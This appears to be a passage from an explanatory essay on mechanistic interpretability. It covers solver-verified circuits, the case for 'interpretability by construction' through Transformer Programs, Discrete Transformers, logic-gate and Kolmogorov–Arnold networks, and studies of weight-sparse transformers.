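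Dickson also argues that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but this couldn't guarantee a safe landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Ammann accepts that guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can include an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and a monitor can switch to a safer system if measurements don't match the model.

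This dispute matters a great deal for drones and laboratories but hardly at all for sorting, which involves only symbols. The limit on extracted programs is instead the range of inputs checked. The people who run a program can deal with that limit quite easily by having it reject any input longer than the check covered. They can't do the same for the news program, because no useful set of sentences is small enough to check in full.

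### Using a solver to test an explanation

The rules so far have been about a program's answers, but a person can also write a rule about how the program works and have a machine look for exceptions. In the two-head program described at the start, someone might propose that the first head always copies the previous token. A check would return position 9, where the head does something else. The person could then correct the description or decide that the exception doesn't matter.

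Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, applies this idea to a network the size of GPT-2. The task is to choose whether a single or double quotation mark should close a quotation. Somani replaced the relevant attention with a small symbolic program and kept a circuit, or subset of the network, with only three connections. A solver then checked four claims about this circuit on 1,280 prompts:

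- It always chooses the same mark as a simple reference program.
- Changes to a prompt that shouldn't matter don't affect its choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary. Removing any one of them changed the choice on 640 prompts.
- Its choice stays the same if each number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01.

All four claims held, and the full set of checks took about 67 seconds. The last claim most needs a proof, because no one could test the infinitely many possible small changes.

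These checks reveal more about how the circuit works than checking only its answers would. In experiments with a much smaller network, Somani replaced some attention heads with symbolic programs and retrained the network. It performed well again, but it had learned to route information around the programs, which a check of its answers alone would have missed. Somani had to change the training so that the network depended on the programs, and then test that it did.

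The proof covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which the solver found a failure. It also applies to a network that Somani modified so that it could be verified, not to the original. Exactness does not guarantee a simple explanation either. Somani tried to isolate a circuit for a nearly identical task, choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket, without first building a symbolic program into it. That circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 of the network's attention heads.

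## What interpretability by construction can claim

Somani's exact circuit for closing brackets kept all 144 of the network's attention heads. One way to avoid such results might be to design a network so that people can understand it from the start. Lee and colleagues call this "interpretability by construction", and Friedman and colleagues describe their networks as "mechanistically interpretable by design". Neither group sets out the argument in steps, but it seems to go roughly as follows:

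1. Each component is a rule that a person can read.
2. Components affect one another only through named variables.
3. If a person can read every part of a model and see how the parts connect, the person can read the whole model.
4. So a person can read any model with this design.

### The parts and their connections

People can read the attention heads, which need at most one branch per query value. They can also read lookup tables that are small or have a pattern. The classifier's weights are decimals, which people can't read in the same way.

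The claim about named variables is mostly true and quite valuable. Each frequency-ranking program has 64 attention heads and 32 lookup tables. Each head reads three variables and each table reads two, so a diagram of everything the components read would have at most 256 arrows. A similar diagram of an ordinary transformer would be little use, because each head can read a mixture of everything earlier components wrote.

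The classifier is again the exception, because it adds up contributions from all the variables. Two variables that no component reads together can therefore still cancel each other out in the final score.

### Readable parts, unreadable whole

The argument for interpretability by construction is weakest in the step from readable parts to a readable whole. A logic gate with two inputs can compute only 16 functions, and a person could learn all of them in an afternoon. Engineers build processors out of such gates, but hardly anyone could work out what a processor does from a list of its gates and wires, even though every part would be readable and every connection visible.

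The frequency-ranking programs are much smaller, with 96 components instead of millions. The two-head program is readable as a whole, but it has only two components. Nobody has measured how many components a person can keep in mind.

The argument would be stronger with a premise that limits how much a reader has to remember at once. Engineers can understand a processor because it consists of modules. Once someone knows that a group of gates adds two numbers, they can forget the gates and think of an adder. Training doesn't encourage a Transformer Program to form modules like this. Any component can read any variable from an earlier layer, so a reader can't safely forget how an earlier part works.

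Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide understanding a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does in the network, and testing those descriptions. They point out that a network built already divided into parts still needs the second and third steps.

### When a collection of features is enough

Friedman and colleagues suggest that readers see a large program as a collection of "individually interpretable feature functions." This weaker claim avoids the problem because it requires only that each feature make sense by itself, not that there be a single algorithm.

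Interpretability by construction works best when the answer is close to a sum of separate pieces of evidence. One program built this way sorts questions into six topics by scoring each word and combining the scores. In an example that starts with "how many people", the features of the word "world" favor the topic "location". But an attention head copies information about a word near the start of the question, which raises the score for "number". A person can understand why that would help without studying the rest of the program.

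Friedman and colleagues also tested a much simpler model that ignores word order and treats each word as separate evidence:

| Task | Simple word model | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a question | 74.8% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Topic of a news article | 89.6% | 90.8% |

On three of the four tasks, the simple model was within 1.2 percentage points of the Transformer Program. This suggests that these three tasks require little more than treating words separately, though it doesn't show that the programs themselves work that way. The reply is therefore most convincing where a simpler, more readable model would do almost as well.

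The claim of interpretability is less convincing for ranking symbols by frequency. In the second program that Lee and colleagues traced, nobody has explained why counting more 3s should lower the score for answering 3. Calling the program a collection of features doesn't help people understand it if nobody can interpret the individual features.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation of a black box is effectively a second model, which can misrepresent the first. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead.

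Friedman and colleagues cite Rudin's paper and say they share its motivation for developing such models. Their programs address the concern about faithfulness, because the code computes the same thing as the hard network. But people affected by a high-stakes decision also need to be able to check the reasons for it. A judge or a loan applicant couldn't do this with 2,000 lines of code and a separate file of weights.

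Rudin's advice is compatible with Lipton's warning. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model, and Lipton warns that choosing a type of model, such as a rule list or a decision tree, doesn't guarantee that the model is interpretable. Someone who accepts both would want a model small enough for the people who rely on it to understand. A Transformer Program could be that small, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

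### From tracing steps to knowing the algorithm

"Interpretable by construction" can therefore mean several things, some much easier to establish than others:

| Claim | What it needs beyond the architecture |
|---|---|
| A person can trace every step for a given input | Time, the classifier weights and preferably a debugger |
| A person can state each component's rule | Variables with few values, and tables that are short or have a pattern |
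| A person can explain a particular answer | Someone to trace it, and a few contributions that clearly decide the result |
| A person knows what each variable means | A short meaning to find, and someone to compare how the program computes the variable with how it uses it |
| A person can predict the program's behavior on new inputs, including its mistakes | Patterns that hold across many inputs, and tests of the predictions |
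| A person knows the algorithm | A short algorithm to find, someone who finds it, and evidence that the program really follows it |

The architecture guarantees the first claim and nearly establishes the second. The others depend on what the network learns and how much work people do afterwards. All six claims hold for the two-head program. For the frequency-ranking programs, Lee and colleagues established the third claim for the inputs they traced, but they did not establish the sixth.

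The order is only approximate. Someone might, for instance, learn to predict a program's mistakes through testing without knowing what most of its variables mean. Correctness isn't on the list because a solver can prove a program correct even if nobody understands it.

Researchers have recovered short D-RASP programs from some ordinary transformers, so the last claim doesn't require a special architecture either. Interpretability by construction would have a stronger case if it made such results more common, and several design choices are meant to do that.

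### Simpler parts can mean more of them

Allowing each query value to match only one key value makes individual heads much simpler. With eight values per variable, a head has 8⁸ possible matching rules, or about 17 million. If each query value could match any set of key values, there would be 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Friedman and colleagues kept the stricter rule because it gives more concise programs, and because their preliminary models with the looser rule were harder to understand.

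Under the stricter rule, some useful operations no longer fit in one head. To sort numbers, for example, a program may need to count how many are smaller than the current one. The looser rule lets one head match 7 with everything from 0 to 6, but the most direct replacement under the stricter rule uses seven heads, one for each smaller number, and a further step to add up their counts. Handwritten RASP programs can sort or reverse a sequence with two layers and one attention head, while the best Transformer Programs for these tasks had three layers of eight heads. The matching rule probably explains only part of this difference, since reversing a sequence doesn't require this kind of comparison.

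Friedman and colleagues also considered letting a head choose the key with the highest score, so it could find, for example, the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. They rejected this because each query value would then need a ranking of all the keys. Eight keys have 40,320 possible rankings, and a reader would have to know the ranking to tell why a head chose one position over another.

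Addition shows how simple parts can lead to a deep program. Lee and colleagues wrote an addition program by hand in which each pair of digits produces a carry, blocks one or passes one on. If the digits add up to nine, their column carries only if the column to its right does. The program moves this information along layer by layer and needs *n* + 2 layers for *n*-digit numbers. There may be a shallower solution, but theirs is a good example of the tradeoff, because the method is familiar from primary school and the program still gets deeper as the numbers get longer.

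The restrictions also lower accuracy on some tasks. Friedman and colleagues reported that the program that labels names in news text had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But when they doubled the vocabulary and sequence length of the algorithmic tasks to 16, ordinary transformers did better on most of them, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case.

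### Finding the readable program

Even if the architecture allows a short and readable program, training may not find it. Friedman and colleagues tested this with the handwritten program for reversing a sequence. They used 16 symbols and sequences of up to 16, and set some of the network's choices by hand before training. They repeated each version three times:

| Choices set by hand | Symbols correct after training |
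|---|---|
| None | 23–24% |
| What every component reads, and both heads' matching rules | 81%, 99.9% and 99.9% |
| The same, except what the second head reads | 14–20% |

With these choices in place, training could usually find the rest of the program, including how to subtract one position from another. But it couldn't reliably find the choices themselves, even though the network could represent a readable solution. Training failed when the choices for even one head were left out.

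Lee and colleagues ask separately whether an architecture can represent a correct program, whether training finds one, and whether anyone can verify it. The same distinctions apply to readability. Designers can make a readable program possible, but they also need training to produce it instead of one of the many unreadable programs that perform equally well.

Adaptive Transformer Programs are an attempt to improve both training and expressive power. Lai-Dang and colleagues changed how the network settles on its choices, added information about position to the counting heads, and let the other heads blend two kinds of attention:

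A = *g* × A_cat + (1 − *g*) × A_score

Here A_cat follows the usual matching rule, A_score depends on learned scores, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the matching rule's apparent uncertainty.

They measured interpretability by lines of code, defined as the number of active rules and operations. On the task of ranking symbols by frequency, accuracy rose from 76.44% to 80.80% and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. On the double histogram task, accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, and the program went from 586 lines to 513. The largest reduction was in question classification, from 5,520 lines to 827, with slightly lower accuracy.

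The comparison may exaggerate the improvement, because the original method scored only 66.78% on double histogram in these experiments but 98.40% in the 2023 paper. On frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues' own implementation averaged 64.98% of symbols correct over five runs, while the original method averaged 81.78%. The two studies used different network sizes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the benefit doesn't seem robust.

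Lai-Dang and colleagues' line counts include branches, attention operations and the classifier's calculations, but their definition doesn't mention the learned scores or the gate *g*. They also don't explain how the extracted code represents the gate. If *g* is strictly between 0 and 1, a head can copy a blend of values, which the original design ruled out so that the code could match the network. The programs may be shorter partly because they describe less of what the network does.

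Shorter code isn't always easier to understand. In one comparison of heads from the two methods' double histogram programs, the original head has seven branches and the new one has four, because positions 0, 3 and 4 all look at position 7, and positions 1, 2 and 5 all look at position 6. The new head is quicker to read, but it is no clearer why those positions belong together.

### Penalties and missing parts

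Another approach is to discourage the network from using parts it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Discrete Transformers that were much larger than their tasks required. They added a small penalty on the size of the output weights during training:

| Task | Lines without penalty | Lines with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add the last two numbers | 78 | 22 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 85 | 42 |
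| Simulate a spring | 96 | 34 |

The typical error of the extracted programs stayed below 0.01. The training penalty on extra parts limits what the network can express only slightly, because the network can still use an extra part if it improves predictions enough. Shortening a program after training may remove things that the network really does. The penalty avoids this because the network itself learns to rely on fewer parts. But solutions with fewer parts aren't necessarily ones that people recognize.

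Researchers can have more control if they remove a type of component altogether. Zhang and colleagues did this for a task that asks for the larger of the last two numbers. With feed-forward components available, the network learned a formula equivalent to

max(*x*, *y*) = *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*)

where *x* is the current number and *y* is the previous one. If *x* is 5 and *y* is 3, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. If they are the other way round, ReLU gives 0 and the answer is still 5. Without any feed-forward components, the network learned a different method, in which an attention head finds the larger number and copies it. Most people would probably find this version easier to explain.

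The same restriction made another task much harder. One-layer networks without feed-forward components failed to learn the parity of two bits in all three attempts, with either one or two attention heads. Two heads should be enough in principle, because one could copy the larger bit and the other the smaller, and their difference would be 1 exactly when the bits differ. So the restriction may have made the solution hard to find without making it impossible.

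Limits on how much each part can read have a similar drawback. Feed-forward components in the Discrete Transformer normally read two variables. A small model with this limit couldn't learn the parity of three bits (its typical error was 0.47), but learned it almost perfectly when each component could read three variables. These restrictions help only if designers have some idea of what kind of solution they want. This is realistic for finding the larger of two numbers, but much less so for tasks where nobody knows a good algorithm in advance.

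### Other designs

Researchers also claim that some other architectures are interpretable, but they support those claims in very different ways. Petersen and colleagues introduced logic-gate networks in 2022. These networks learn which two-input logic gate to use at each point in a circuit. They fit the argument for interpretability by construction almost perfectly, since every gate is one of 16 simple functions. But Petersen and colleagues developed them mainly to run quickly, and a network's speed and accuracy don't show whether anyone can follow its circuit.

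Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, replace each ordinary weight with a learned curve. A person can plot a curve and may recognize it as, say, a square or a sine wave. Liu and colleagues supported their claims about interpretability mostly with worked examples from mathematics and physics. Large networks are still hard to understand, because a single layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 curves.

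Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured interpretability more systematically in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained transformers to predict Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string, and searched for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do each task. They measured interpretability by counting the connections in these circuits. At the same level of performance, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model.

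Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy, so they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. It detects the opening quotation mark, identifies its type, and copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. In tests, the full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence of understanding, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure they hadn't seen.

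Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and use, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a model sparser makes it more interpretable but less capable, although increasing its size can partly make up for this. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

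Small circuits for chosen tasks also don't show how much of the whole model people can understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined this by sampling nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places.

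They then tested the description on new text. Restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. A description also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. These are the shares of weights whose descriptions reliably passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
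|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but it doesn't make every part readable. Even in the best model, 85% of the sampled weights had no description that passed reliably. Among the weights that mattered most to the sparse models' predictions, about a quarter had a description that passed. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that a full understanding would require more, and a person could know when every weight matters without knowing what the weights compute together.
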